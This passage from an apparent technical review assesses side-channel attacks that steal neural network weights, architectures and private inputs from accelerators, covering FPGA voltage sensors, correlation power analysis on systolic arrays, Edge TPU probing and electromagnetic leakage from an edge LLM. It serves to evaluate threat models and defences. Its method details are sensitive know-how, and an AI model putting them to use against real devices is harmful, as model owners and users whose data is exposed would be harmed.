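where I is the current, and R and L are the resistance and inductance of the wiring. Logic slows down when its supply voltage falls, so a circuit that measures its own speed can serve as a voltmeter. If two customers shared an FPGA, one of them could load such a circuit and watch the other's accelerator without ever seeing the board.

The usual sensor is a time-to-digital converter (TDC). It sends a clock signal down a chain of small delay elements and records how far the signal gets in a fixed time. Suppose the chain has 64 elements, and the attacker calibrates it so that the signal normally reaches the 32nd. If the neighbour's multipliers start up and the voltage drops, the signal may reach only the 29th. A series of these readings forms a coarse power trace.

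Attackers can also measure voltage with a ring oscillator, a loop whose frequency varies with the voltage, but it is slower than a TDC and easier for a cloud provider to detect. Meyers also describes sensors made from the FPGA's ordinary routing wires, which are harder to detect because they lack the TDC's conspicuous chain.

### What remote attackers have recovered

The best evidence on weights comes from an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, but it is limited. They attacked the first three weights of a binarized network, so they had only eight combinations to test. The attacker knew the inputs and the architecture, and the sensor started at the same time as the victim. A single multiply-accumulate unit gave too weak a signal, so the researchers placed 256 copies on the chip.

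The experiment was much easier than an attack on a real accelerator because all 256 copies carried out the same calculation and their signals added up. In a working accelerator, parallel units process different weights, and Brosch and colleagues found in simulations that each unit's signal hides the others. Dubey and colleagues didn't show that their attack works with fewer copies and more traces, but they believe it would, and they may well be right.

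Remote attacks that recover a network's architecture have got further. Yan and colleagues targeted the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), an open-source design that is much more complex than the home-made accelerators in most earlier work. They generated 160 random networks of 2 to 16 layers, ran them on an FPGA next to a TDC, and trained a model to translate a voltage trace into a list of layers. Once the model is trained, the attacker needs only one trace from the victim.

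The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 1%, which matches the result on the training traces. The error rate is the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the list, divided by the true number of layers. On test traces it was 2% when the networks processed handwritten digits and about 15% when they processed the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. According to the paper, the test traces came from the same 160 networks as the training traces, so the experiment is better evidence that an attacker can recognise a known network from a new recording than that an attacker can work out an unfamiliar one.

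Results also depended on where the sensor was. When Yan and colleagues moved it to other parts of the chip without retraining, the error rate of their better model rose from 14% to between 25% and 51%. Adding some training traces from each location lowered it to between 15% and 23%. A tenant might not be able to choose the sensor's location, but could train on traces from several.

Yan and colleagues found that the translation model relied most on the beginning of the trace, before most of the computation. They suspect that the leak comes from the processor sending each layer's settings to the accelerator. If so, defenders who hide the arithmetic would do little to hide the architecture.

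NVDLA also exists in finished products, such as some of Nvidia's Jetson modules for robots, as a fixed part of the chip. Nobody can load a TDC next to it there, so the attack in *MERCURY* applies only to NVDLA on an FPGA.

Meyers's thesis examines folding, another complication of realistic designs. To save space, an accelerator may use one physical unit for several neurons in turn. A layer of 64 neurons with fourfold folding has 16 units, and its trace can look like that of a smaller layer. A classifier trained on unfolded layers got the number of neurons right only 44% of the time on folded ones. When the attack first identified the degree of folding, its second step chose correctly among 16, 20, 32 and 64 neurons every time, at least in the fourfold case that Meyers reports in detail.

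Unlike most of this literature, the thesis tests the attack on a different board from the one used for training. The attack recognized the folding with at least 93% accuracy, even when the target ran at 70°C and the training board at room temperature. The setup helped the attacker by averaging each trace over 100 inferences and providing extra signals from the accelerator that marked where each layer began and ended.

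The thesis also covers attacks that recover private inputs. Meyers and colleagues trained a network to turn voltage traces directly into images or sound. It needs only a single trace, and the weights on the attacker's practice board need not match the victim's. Meyers reports in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators* that up to 96% of the reconstructions were recognisable. However, the target images were small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

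### Whether cloud customers share FPGAs

All these remote attacks assume that the attacker's circuit and the victim's accelerator are on the same FPGA, which the researchers arranged themselves on boards in their own laboratories. *A Practical Remote Power Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators in Cloud FPGAs* (Tian, Moini and colleagues, 2023) moved the experiment to F1 machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The sensor took a reading every five clock cycles and automatically detected when the victim began to compute. The traces were good enough to reveal the dimensions of a matrix multiplication, but a simple vector addition drew too little power to distinguish from noise.

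The experiment showed that voltage sensing works on real cloud hardware, but the researchers acted as both attacker and victim. They put the sensor and the victim circuit into a single design and loaded it themselves because, they write, AWS gives each user the full FPGA.

AWS still appears to assign each FPGA to only one customer at a time. When Amazon introduced F1 in 2016, its employee Jeff Barr described the FPGAs as "dedicated to the instance", according to AIwire's *AWS Embraces FPGAs, ‘Elastic’ GPUs* (2016). AWS set F1's retirement for December 20, 2025. F1's successor, F2, comes with one, two or eight whole FPGAs, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*. The AWS developer guide describes each chip as having one part for Amazon's management logic and one for the customer's design, with no part for a second customer.

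Customers may share the rest of the machine. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*, several accounts might use the same physical server by default. Another customer could therefore be using the next board, perhaps on the same power supply. Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2020) showed in *C3APSULe* that FPGA boards with a common power supply can send each other messages through it. But the sender deliberately switched large circuits on and off, and an accelerator that isn't set up to send a signal would be much harder to read.

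As of late 2026, no large public cloud seems to offer FPGAs shared between customers, so a threat model that relies on a stranger using the same chip doesn't match a service customers can buy. A provider could introduce sharing, which researchers have proposed for years because it would use the chips more fully.

The research is more relevant to designs that combine parts from several vendors. A company may buy a video decoder from one firm and an encryption block from another and load both next to its own neural network. If one of the blocks contains a hidden voltage sensor, the attacker can take measurements from inside the chip. This attacker is the supplier from the previous section, using a TDC instead of a probe.

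### Software that reads the power meter

Processors measure their own power use to manage heat and battery life, and software can sometimes read the measurements. Intel's interface for this, RAPL, updates about a thousand times a second. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used RAPL to recover the architectures of networks running on ordinary processors, including a 152-layer ResNet. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy, measured by edit distance, and the layers' settings about equally well.

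Such slow readings can be enough to recover an architecture because layers last a long time. A layer that runs for 10 milliseconds spans ten readings, and its average power and duration depend on its type and size. But each multiplication that uses a weight lasts around a nanosecond. On a processor with three billion clock cycles a second, one RAPL reading averages the power of three million cycles, so the effect of any one weight almost vanishes.

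An attacker who can make the processor repeat the same operation for long enough can recover a faint signal by averaging the power readings. *PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, 2021) extracted cipher keys this way through RAPL, Intel's power-reporting interface. Recovering one AES key took 26 hours with very little noise and 277 hours under realistic conditions. An AES key has 16 to 32 bytes, whereas even a small image network has millions of weights, so the same approach looks hopeless for copying a whole model.

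*PLATYPUS* also prompted restrictions on reading the counters. Linux now lets only administrators read them by default, and Intel changed its processors' microcode to blur the readings when the processor's protected enclaves are in use. A cloud customer who is an administrator inside a virtual machine normally can't read the host's counters either. But restricting the counters may not be enough, because Gao and colleagues got similar results from the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary users can read on a machine without virtualisation.

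None of this was done on an accelerator. GPUs report their power through the driver, but the readings are even less suited to finding weights. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) found that the built-in meter on Nvidia's A100 and H100 samples only 25% of the running time. Weerasena and Mishra point out that an attacker who controls the host's firmware or operating system might get the memory counts from performance counters, with no probe or Trojan. In many systems, that attacker could also copy the model from memory.

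### What chip makers promise about physical attacks

In a data centre, the operator's staff have the best physical access to the chips. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from them. The processor encrypts a customer's memory and gives the customer a signed statement proving that the protection is on. For a model owner who rents GPUs, it matters whether this protection also works against someone measuring the chip with a probe.

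In its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, a technology for protecting virtual machines, AMD covers an attacker who removes memory chips and reads them afterwards. It excludes attacks on the memory bus while the machine is running, on the grounds that they are complex and require a lot of local access. It also leaves software developers to deal with many side channels.

Nvidia switches off the H100's performance counters in confidential mode to prevent side-channel attacks. It doesn't encrypt the GPU's main memory, arguing that everyday attack tools can't reach memory inside the chip package. That argument is only about reading data from the memory, so customers can't conclude from it that they're safe from someone who measures the GPU's power cable.

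In three 2025 papers, *Battering RAM*, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, researchers gained physical access to a server's memory by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. The interposer in *Battering RAM* cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two attacks cost less than $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, they extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation statements, and could then also make a GPU workload appear protected when it wasn't. On AMD machines, they extracted cryptographic keys from software running inside protected virtual machines. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside their threat models.

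These attacks undermine the argument that nobody would go to the trouble of attaching equipment to a server. A technician with a few minutes alone and a reason to reboot the machine could install an interposer. The same technician could clip a sensor to a power cable, and the vendors' documents would offer the customer no more protection against the sensor than against the interposer. However, these are not power or electromagnetic attacks, and they don't make it any more likely that someone can recover weights from a GPU's radiation.

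### Thefts outside the laboratory

There appears to be no public record of anyone stealing a neural network through a power or electromagnetic side channel outside research. The best-known leaks happened in simpler ways. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared with that customer.

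This is some evidence that thieves prefer easier methods when they have them, and weaker evidence that nobody has used a side channel. Someone who buys a camera and measures it at home leaves no entry in the maker's logs, and a copied model may be hard to recognise after a little retraining. The lack of known cases is somewhat stronger evidence for data centres, because an insider has to attach equipment to a machine that other people inspect.

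## How much the attacker must know about the hardware

An attacker who can measure a chip still has to know what to look for in the measurements. To use correlation power analysis (CPA), for example, the attacker has to predict how many bits change in a particular register at a particular moment. This prediction depends on circuit details that the maker may never have published.

Attackers in published work know very different amounts about the hardware. Researchers who design an accelerator themselves and load it onto an FPGA know every register and can look up every gate. Someone who attacks a product built on an open-source design such as NVDLA knows nearly as much. Other makers publish the number of multipliers, the number format and the software tools, but not the order in which the chip performs operations. Google's Edge TPU is close to the other extreme. According to Kurian and colleagues,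 Google has not disclosed its internal design, instruction set or even clock frequency.

How much the attacker must know about the hardware depends on the goal. An attacker can recover an architecture by comparing whole traces without knowing why they differ, but recovering weights with correlation power analysis (CPA) requires predicting individual partial sums.

### What a CPA guess has to get right

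Suppose a neuron has the weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 and receives the inputs 2, 1, 4 and 3. The products are 6, 5, 24 and 21, and their sum is 56. One chip adds the products from first to last, and another adds them from last to first. Both keep the running total in a register that starts at zero.

| Step | Total, first to last | Bits changed | Total, last to first | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
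| 1 | 6 | 2 | 21 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 45 | 3 |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | 50 | 5 |
| 4 | 56 | 4 | 56 | 2 |

Only the final total is the same. An attacker who assumes the wrong order will test guesses for the first weight at a moment when the chip is using the fourth. With random inputs, none of the guesses will stand out, however many traces the attacker collects. A third chip might add the products in pairs, 6 + 5 and 24 + 21, and then add the two results, so it would never produce the totals 35 and 50.

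The attacker also has to know which old value each total overwrites. In a wavefront array, one kind of systolic array, each unit keeps its running total and receives new weights and inputs, so its register goes from 6 to 11, which changes three bits. In an array like that of Google's TPU, each unit keeps its weight and passes the total to its neighbour, so the register that holds 11 next receives the second total for the next set of inputs. If that set begins with 1 and 2, the new total is 3·1 + 5·2 = 13, and going from 11 to 13 changes two bits. The attacker therefore needs a different prediction for each array, even though the weights and arithmetic are the same.

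Trial and error can fill some gaps. If the attacker knows that the chip adds one product at a time, they can test each of the four inputs as the first, then each of the remaining three as the second, and so on. That takes at most ten attempts, although there are 24 possible orders. But it works only if the right guess produces a clear peak, and the first product is where CPA is most ambiguous. When the attacker doesn't know the number of parallel units or the leakage model either, the possibilities multiply. (On a GPU, software sets much of the order, and the BarraCUDA team learned it by disassembling the inference code.)

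### Weight recovery on known designs

Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*, attacked 3-by-3 versions of both kinds of array, each built on an FPGA with nine eight-bit weights. Their attacker knows the accelerator's architecture and everything about the network except the weights, and can feed in any data but doesn't need to see the outputs. They argue that an attacker will know the architecture if the product uses open-source or standard hardware.

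Ordinary CPA often mistook the first weight in a sum for half or double its value, which made its estimates of the later weights wrong too. In one attempt on the TPU-style array, it gave −46, −10 and −52 for weights that were −92, −20 and −104. The researchers therefore tested several candidates for the first weight on the later sums. With 20,000 traces, this method recovered all nine weights from the wavefront array. With 50,000 traces from the TPU-style array, it recovered six weights and narrowed the other three to two possible combinations.

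These arrays are tiny compared with the one in Google's first TPU, which had 65,536 multipliers. Yoshida and colleagues expect a similar procedure to work on larger arrays "in principle", given more traces or a probe that picks out one unit. Their experiment shows that the method works when the attacker can compute every register value, but it provides little information about how an attacker would learn to compute those values on a product.

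In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky assume that someone attacking a TPU-style array knows every implementation detail except the weights, reasoning that hardware designs are usually public. (Horváth and colleagues omit this requirement when they classify the attack, so their table makes it look easier than it is.) Méndez Real and Salvador take the opposite view. Each view fits some products. The design of an FPGA accelerator generated by a free tool is public, but the Edge TPU's is not.

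Li and colleagues recovered the weights of a single column of three multipliers from 20,000 traces. On a 3-by-3 array, CPA recovered only one of the three columns, even with 460,000 traces. The attack failed in the same way on simulated traces without noise, so noise wasn't the main cause. In this layout, inputs travel from column to column, so the same input can affect multipliers in two columns at once. The bit changes in one such pair had a correlation of 0.29, enough for one column's activity to favour wrong guesses about another.

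Brosch and colleagues treat the other units in Yoshida's wavefront and TPU-style arrays as independent of the targeted one, since they process different inputs. The figures from Li and colleagues suggest that this is only roughly true of the TPU-style layout. Even so, that layout is probably easier to attack than one in which every unit in a row receives the same input in the same cycle.

To separate the columns, Li and colleagues gave the attacker an identical device to program. The last column is the easiest to attack because inputs stop there. After recovering that column's weights, the attacker loads them onto the second device, sets all other weights to zero and records a trace for every input used on the target. Subtracting these traces from the target's removes most of the last column's contribution, so the attacker can move on to the next column. This method recovered all nine weights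 from 40,000 traces of the target. The second device needs even more measurements than the target, with 120,000 traces recorded on it for a run that used 60,000 target traces.

The experiment also shows that an attack can fail if the attacker uses the wrong leakage model. With a simpler version of the subtraction, Li and colleagues recovered the last column from 20,000 traces by predicting how many bits change in the register. When they instead predicted how many one-bits the register holds, they recovered none of the columns from 460,000 traces. Predicting the change in a single bit also failed.

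### Attacking a chip without its design

Kurian and colleagues worked around the secrecy surrounding the Edge TPU with an attack that doesn't require predicting register values. To find the chip's signal, they first removed the fan and heat sink and scanned the surface in a 10-by-10 grid with an electromagnetic probe. They ignored frequencies up to 240 MHz, which the module's datasheet assigns to other functions such as Wi-Fi, and found a strong signal at 500 MHz. That frequency matches Google's claim of four trillion operations a second if the chip has a 64-by-64 grid of multipliers, as an earlier study had assumed. At 500 MHz, those 4,096 units would perform 4.1 trillion operations a second if each did one multiplication and one addition per cycle.

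To identify a layer, Kurian and colleagues loaded test models onto the chip, one for each of about 5,500 possible layer settings, and compared their traces with the target's. These measurements replaced the predictions that other attackers compute from a design. They kept the best match and fixed that layer in all later test models before moving to the next. The process took about three hours per layer, or almost eight days for the 63 layers of MobileNet V2.

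The attacker needs control of the chip rather than knowledge of it. They must be able to compile models for it, which Google's public compiler makes easy, and the device must accept those models. A manufacturer can configure a product to run only signed models. In that case, the attacker could try recording the test models on a development board with the same chip, but Kurian and colleagues assume that the attacker can swap models on a single setup.

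When they measured 99.91% accuracy on layer settings, the researchers also assumed that the attacker correctly guesses some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 networks they tested, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the trace reveals only one of the two. Where the chip adds the outputs, the researchers could find the other source by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, one layer at a time, and looking for a drop in activity. This didn't work where the chip concatenates the outputs. A wrong guess doesn't prevent the attacker from recovering the settings of later layers, but an attacker who wants to train a substitute needs the connections too.

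It is odd to assume that someone trying to steal a model can set its weights to zero, because anyone who can edit individual weights in a model file can usually copy the whole file. Kurian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the same effect by inducing faults in the chip or controlling the first layer's inputs, but they leave both methods outside the paper's scope.

There is little evidence that anyone can recover weights from a closed commercial chip. In their review of earlier work, Kurian and colleagues mention an electromagnetic attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. It recovered only a few one-bit weights from a network whose layer settings the attacker already knew.

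The strongest result against a hidden design is an attack on AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), an accelerator that AMD supplies in encrypted form for its FPGAs. Gongye, Luo and colleagues describe the attack in *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration* (2024). Lomet, Salvador and colleagues report in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025) that the attack used electromagnetic traces to work out how the DPU divides up its input, how many channels and pixels it processes in parallel and which part of the hardware handles each channel. Kurian and colleagues report that the attack also recovered the weights of the first two layers of a convolutional network.

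So encrypting the design did not protect the weights. However, Brosch and colleagues point out that the weight recovery works only for convolution kernels, and only when the attacker sets all inputs but one to zero. This keeps most of the other products at zero, so they don't obscure the one of interest. The device's owner may be able to supply such inputs, but an insider who records a customer's ordinary images can't.

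An attacker may be able to learn a hidden design without any power or electromagnetic measurements. AMD's source code for the DPU is on GitHub, encrypted under the IEEE 1735 standard. *Evil from Within* (2023) says recovering the design is feasible because other researchers have found ways to extract keys from that standard. A finished product also contains the design in the data that configures its FPGA. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could recover this data unencrypted, even from encrypted files, by optically probing the back of the chip. Academics had tested this on AMD's 7-series FPGAs, but AMD considers such attacks outside the threat model for those chips.

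An attacker who gets that far may not need CPA. In the accelerators that Lomet and colleagues attacked, the designer builds the weights into the on-chip memory when generating the circuit, so the configuration data probably contains them.

Lomet and colleagues studied FINN, a free tool that turns a network into an FPGA circuit in which all layers run at the same time on different data. FINN is public, but the designer chooses how many units work in parallel (the folding) and how many bits each number has. An attacker needs to know both for CPA. For example, the number of bits determines the list of candidate values for each weight, which has 16 entries for four bits and 64 for six.

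The researchers built eight versions of an accelerator for a five-layer network, combining four degrees of folding with two number formats. They recorded 800 traces of each version with a voltage sensor on the same FPGA, reduced each trace from about 129,000 samples to a few dozen values, and trained a classifier on most of the traces. On the rest, the classifier identified these settings with more than 95% accuracy from a single trace and 99.96% accuracy when it averaged four, even though the inputs were unknown and Linux was running on the same chip.

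But the attacker already knew the network and had only eight versions to choose from, because every layer used the same settings. If each of the five layers could have any of the eight combinations, there would be 32,768 versions, too many to build and record one by one. An attacker would then have to classify each layer separately while the others are running, which the experiment did not test. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can fill in a few missing details of a known type of accelerator, but it provides no evidence about unknown types.

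Other researchers cite this kind of work to justify assuming that the attacker knows the design. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, reconstruct input images and say that their attack benefits from knowing the circuit's parallelism, scheduling and memory access. They list three ways an attacker could learn these details: the victim may use a public framework, an earlier attack like that of Gongye and colleagues may have revealed them, or the attacker can observe the victim's power use over many runs. All three are plausible, but the researchers didn't have to try any of them because they wrote the victim circuit themselves.

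Their results depend on such details. If the circuit processes the red, green and blue parts of an image one after another, the attacker can reconstruct a colour image. If it processes them in parallel, which they say is more common in fast designs, the attacker gets a greyscale image and has to guess the colours.

### Getting a second copy of the chip

Horváth and colleagues assume that the attacker has a profiling device identical to the target, which is reasonable for many targets. Anyone can buy microcontrollers, FPGA boards and consumer GPUs, and Google has sold the Edge TPU on development boards. A data-centre GPU costs far more, but a company or a government can afford one.

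The assumption that an attacker can profile a chip like the target is less reasonable for chips that their makers mostly rent out, such as Amazon's Trainium and Google's largest TPUs. Customers can run their own models on a rented chip, but they can't put a probe on it. Profiling requires both, and few people other than the operator's staff and suppliers can do both. The staff and suppliers also have the best access to the target, so the need to profile a chip mainly limits outsiders.

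A chip made for a single product is an intermediate case. The attacker can buy a second unit, but it may run only the maker's network. If so, the attacker can practise measurements on it and keep it as a spare, but can't use it for methods that require known weights, such as the subtraction that Li and colleagues used.

*Guess My Weight*, from October 2026, shows how much a profiled attack can require even on a simple chip. It targeted an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a network with 67 weights. For profiling, the researchers gave the network 500 different sets of random weights and recorded 50,000 traces in total. They then fixed the weights and attacked the first one in the first layer, using inputs of their choice. They knew where in the computation its multiplication took place and assumed that the weight was between −2 and 2.

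The attack recovered all 32 bits of the weight. In 100 trials with traces drawn at random from a set of 5,000, it succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. Yoshida and colleagues and Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of traces on their arrays, but most of the work in this attack went into the profiling. It also needed few traces because the target was a slow processor that does one multiplication at a time, so the number doesn't carry over to an accelerator.

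The researchers profiled and attacked the same board, reprogramming it between the two phases. They leave testing the templates on another device to future work. The result is therefore a best case, since two chips of the same type differ slightly, and so do two measurement setups.

The attacker's software must also match the target's. This microcontroller has a circuit for floating-point multiplication, but the researchers compiled their program not to use it. The chip instead multiplied with a multi-step software routine, and the templates describe that routine's power use. An attacker who bought the right chip but compiled the program differently would be profiling a different computation.

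The evidence that profiles transfer between copies is better when the attacker wants to learn about the design. Meyers's classifier for folding, described in the previous section, also worked on a second board. This doesn't guarantee that profiles for weights would transfer, because folding changes the pattern of an entire trace, while a weight changes only a few points in it. The subtraction in the attack by Li and colleagues might tolerate some mismatch. If the second chip drew 5% less power for the same operations, about 5% of the unwanted signal would remain.

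### Whether to count on a secret design

Evaluators of security products usually assume that the attacker knows the design. This follows a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key remains secret. The principle applies well to accelerators, because a company can replace a leaked key but not the chips in cameras it has already sold. Its engineers, contractors and manufacturers all know something about the design, and any of them might leak it. Only one attacker has to reverse-engineer the design, because others can reuse the results. For example, anyone who attacks AMD's DPU today can start from what Gongye and colleagues published.

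An evaluator who doesn't know the design may also wrongly conclude that it is secure. If a laboratory had tested the 3-by-3 array of Li and colleagues without knowing what its registers hold, it might have chosen the Hamming weight as its leakage model, recorded 460,000 traces, recovered nothing and declared the weights safe. With the right leakage model and a second device, 40,000 traces of the target were enough to recover all the weights. A maker who wants a meaningful test should therefore give the evaluator the design, even if it never publishes it.

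An estimate of risk has to include the work of learning the design, which real attackers must do and most researchers don't. Yoshida and colleagues could compute register values without first working out the design. Someone attacking the Edge TPU would have to find out how its registers are arranged, and the team that studied it with a professional probe station did not recover the weights. Treating the two chips as equally exposed would therefore exaggerate the danger to the Edge TPU. Evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, take this into account. They rate an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it takes, and by how closely the maker guards the design information the attacker needs.

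Whether to assume the attacker knows the chip's design depends on the decision. A company choosing protections for a chip that will be in use for ten years should assume that the design will become known, since it can't add most of those protections later. Someone estimating whether a thief will copy a particular camera's network next year can treat the design's secrecy as an obstacle, but should ask how many other products use the same chip. An attacker who learns the design once can attack every network that runs on it. The effort per stolen model may therefore be small for a popular accelerator, but a chip used in a single niche product yields only one network, and few networks of that kind are likely to be worth months of a specialist's time.

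## What the attacker already knows about the model and its inputs

Besides the hardware, an attacker has to know the network's architecture and inputs to recover its weights, and usually has to know the weights to recover exact inputs. A researcher with a development board knows all of this from the start, but the buyer of a finished product may know only some of it.

### Products that reuse public architectures

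Horváth and colleagues argue that companies mostly deploy a few common architectures, so an attacker who guesses a standard design will usually be right. Etim and colleagues argue the same for FPGA accelerators and give VGG, a public family of image classifiers, as an example. Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori write in *Talking Traces* that smaller companies often rely on public pretrained models, whose weights the attacker can also download.

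This is a good argument for ordinary products, but an attacker who wants the weights needs more than the name of the architecture. Horváth and colleagues themselves write that leading closed models are usually modified versions of common ones. If a camera maker removes a quarter of the kernels in every layer of MobileNet to save power, an attacker who correctly recognises MobileNet will expect a sum of 32 products in one of the early layers, where the chip adds only 24.

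Attackers can sometimes find such changes in the traces, but the published methods search a limited range. All the architecture attacks that Horváth and colleagues reviewed assume square kernels, and most also assume an odd kernel width from 1 to 11 and a stride of one or two pixels. A new type of layer could defeat these methods because the attacker would have no recordings of it to compare with the trace.

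Horváth and colleagues tested the assumption about square kernels on a ZCU104, an AMD board with an FPGA. For an input of height ih and width iw, a kernel of height kh and width kw that moves s pixels at a time stops at

C = ((iw − kw + 1)/s) · ((ih − kh + 1)/s)

positions, and the layer performs M = kh·kw·C multiplications. On a 224-by-224 image with s = 1, a 1-by-4 kernel needs 198,016 multiplications and a 2-by-2 kernel 198,916, a difference of less than half a percent. The two electromagnetic traces looked almost the same, though one was slightly longer. An attacker who considered only square kernels could easily have mistaken the first kernel for the second.

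The researchers then compared a 3-by-4 kernel with a 4-by-3 one on a 28-by-28 image. Both kernels take 650 positions and need 7,800 multiplications, but their traces were visibly different. An attacker who allows for other shapes can tell at least some of them apart. This takes more work because the attacker needs a reference recording for each shape, and allowing any height and width up to 11 raises the number of shapes from six to 121. The test was also easy, because it used averaged traces of single layers whose shapes the researchers already knew.

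For most products, a threat model should assume that the attacker knows the architecture or can find it out. The maker may name it in the documentation, and physical attacks are better at recovering architectures than at recovering anything else. Nanowerk (2026) reports on an attack that recovers them at long range from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. The main exception is a heavily customised network on an FPGA. Even there, not knowing the architecture only delays an attacker who owns the device and can test one guess after another.

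### What reaches the first layer

Ordinary correlation power analysis (CPA) needs known inputs that vary from run to run, but the attacker doesn't have to choose them. Mohammadi and colleagues nonetheless list chosen inputs among the assumptions of weight recovery, and many experiments use them. The distinction matters little on a development board, where the researcher writes the input numbers directly into memory. In a product, an attacker who can choose what the device sees or hears may still not know the numbers that reach the first layer.

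| Device | What the attacker can supply | What the first layer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Development board | Exact numbers | The same numbers |
| Camera | A picture on a screen | Pixel values after blur, sensor noise and resizing |
| Face recogniser that runs after a face detector | A picture of a face | A crop whose edges the detector chose |
| Chatbot on a device | Any text | A fixed list of numbers for each word or part of a word |
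| Vibration monitor sealed inside a machine | Very little | Processed sensor readings |

Small errors in the attacker's estimate of the input can matter a lot. Suppose the attacker expects a pixel value of 128, sensor noise makes it 127, and the weight is 3. The attacker predicts a product of 384, which has two one-bits in binary, but the chip computes 381, which has seven. Many such errors weaken the correlation for the correct weight, so the attacker needs more traces.

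A camera's owner can reduce the errors, for example by showing it plain, evenly lit pictures, or by reading the stored photo and repeating the resizing on a computer. This may well be enough, but the weight-recovery experiments in earlier sections fed numbers directly to the chip, so they don't show how many extra traces a camera would need.

Some devices keep the input encrypted until the chip processes it. Horváth and colleagues give this as a reason to attack the chip, since tapping the input cable would reveal nothing about the user's data. The encryption also hinders an attacker trying to steal the model, who can no longer replace the camera's signal with exact values they choose but can still hold a picture in front of the lens.

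Setting inputs to zero requires much more control. It is useful when a chip multiplies several pairs of numbers at once and stores only their sum, for example

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄.

Consider an accelerator that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ with eight-bit weights. An attacker who can see only the effect of y has to consider 256⁴ combinations of weights, about 4.3 billion. If the attacker sets x₂, x₃ and x₄ to zero, y is just w₁x₁, leaving 256 candidates for w₁. Repeating this for each weight takes 1,024 guesses in total. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Kraken* to recover weights from a GPU.

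A camera's owner would struggle to give the network an input that is zero everywhere except at one pixel. If they show the camera a black screen with one bright dot, the lens blurs the dot and the resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. If the software also subtracts the average brightness from every pixel, as many image networks require, black becomes a negative number instead of zero. A threat model that assumes zeroed inputs should therefore explain how the attacker gets past the sensor and its software, beyond saying that they own the device.

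With a large language model, the attacker can't set individual inputs to zero. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens with 2,048 numbers each. The attacker can choose any token but can't change one of its numbers without changing the others. Because the model is public, the attacker knows these numbers. In a proprietary model, the lookup table is secret too, so an attacker who chooses the text still doesn't know the numeric inputs.

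### How known weights reveal an exact input

An attacker gets only one trace of a private input, but the network multiplies each input value by many weights, so that trace contains many measurements of the same value. If the attacker knows the weights, they can use correlation power analysis (CPA) to recover the input, rather than using known inputs to recover the weights.

Batina and colleagues recovered the inputs of a neural network running on a microcontroller, as Méndez Real and Salvador describe. They cut one trace into pieces, one for each weight that the first layer multiplied by the targeted input, and correlated the pieces with the predictions for each possible input value. In a later version, the first layer had 500 neurons and so provided 500 pieces. They counted a value as recovered if it was correct to two decimal places.

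The table of products in the first section also works in this direction. If the known weights are 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the unknown pixel is 3, the products have 2, 2, 4 and 3 one-bits. A pixel of 5 would give 2, 4, 3 and 3. An attacker who didn't know the weights couldn't calculate either list. (A pixel of 6 ties with 3, just as the weight 6 did.)

The attacker needs only the first layer's weights, which in VGG-16 are 1,728 of about 138 million. For pixels not on the image's edge, the first layer multiplies each colour value by 576 different weights. These multiplications would give the attacker plenty of measurements if they happened one after another. An accelerator performs many of them at the same time, so the attacker can't divide the trace into individual multiplications, and the success on a microcontroller is weak evidence of how well the method would work on an accelerator.

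In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) criticise the attack by Wei and colleagues, objecting that an attacker can't always know every weight in the first layer. Wei and colleagues recorded chosen images instead of assuming known weights. The objection doesn't apply to a product built on an open-weight model. It may not apply to a customised version either, since developers who adapt a public image network often leave its early layers unchanged.

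An attacker who accurately copied the weights in an earlier attack can also use them. An attacker who owns another unit of the same product may not need the weights, because they can run known images on that unit and compare the recordings with the victim's trace.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful public weights can be to an attacker. The researchers recorded electromagnetic traces from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, while its processor ran Llama 3.2 1B. Just before choosing a token, the model multiplies a hidden state of 2,048 numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token. The researchers trained a network to estimate the hidden state from a trace, then multiplied the estimate by the same matrix, which is public. For 50 health and privacy keywords that they had used in training, the correct token scored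 highest 94.3% of the time.

Words left out of the training were much harder to recover. The correct token was among the top 100 candidates for 67% of the traces but never in the top five. For the word "clinic", an earlier version of the attack ranked related words such as "doctor" and "patient" highly. An attacker could learn the topic of a conversation this way, but not its exact words.

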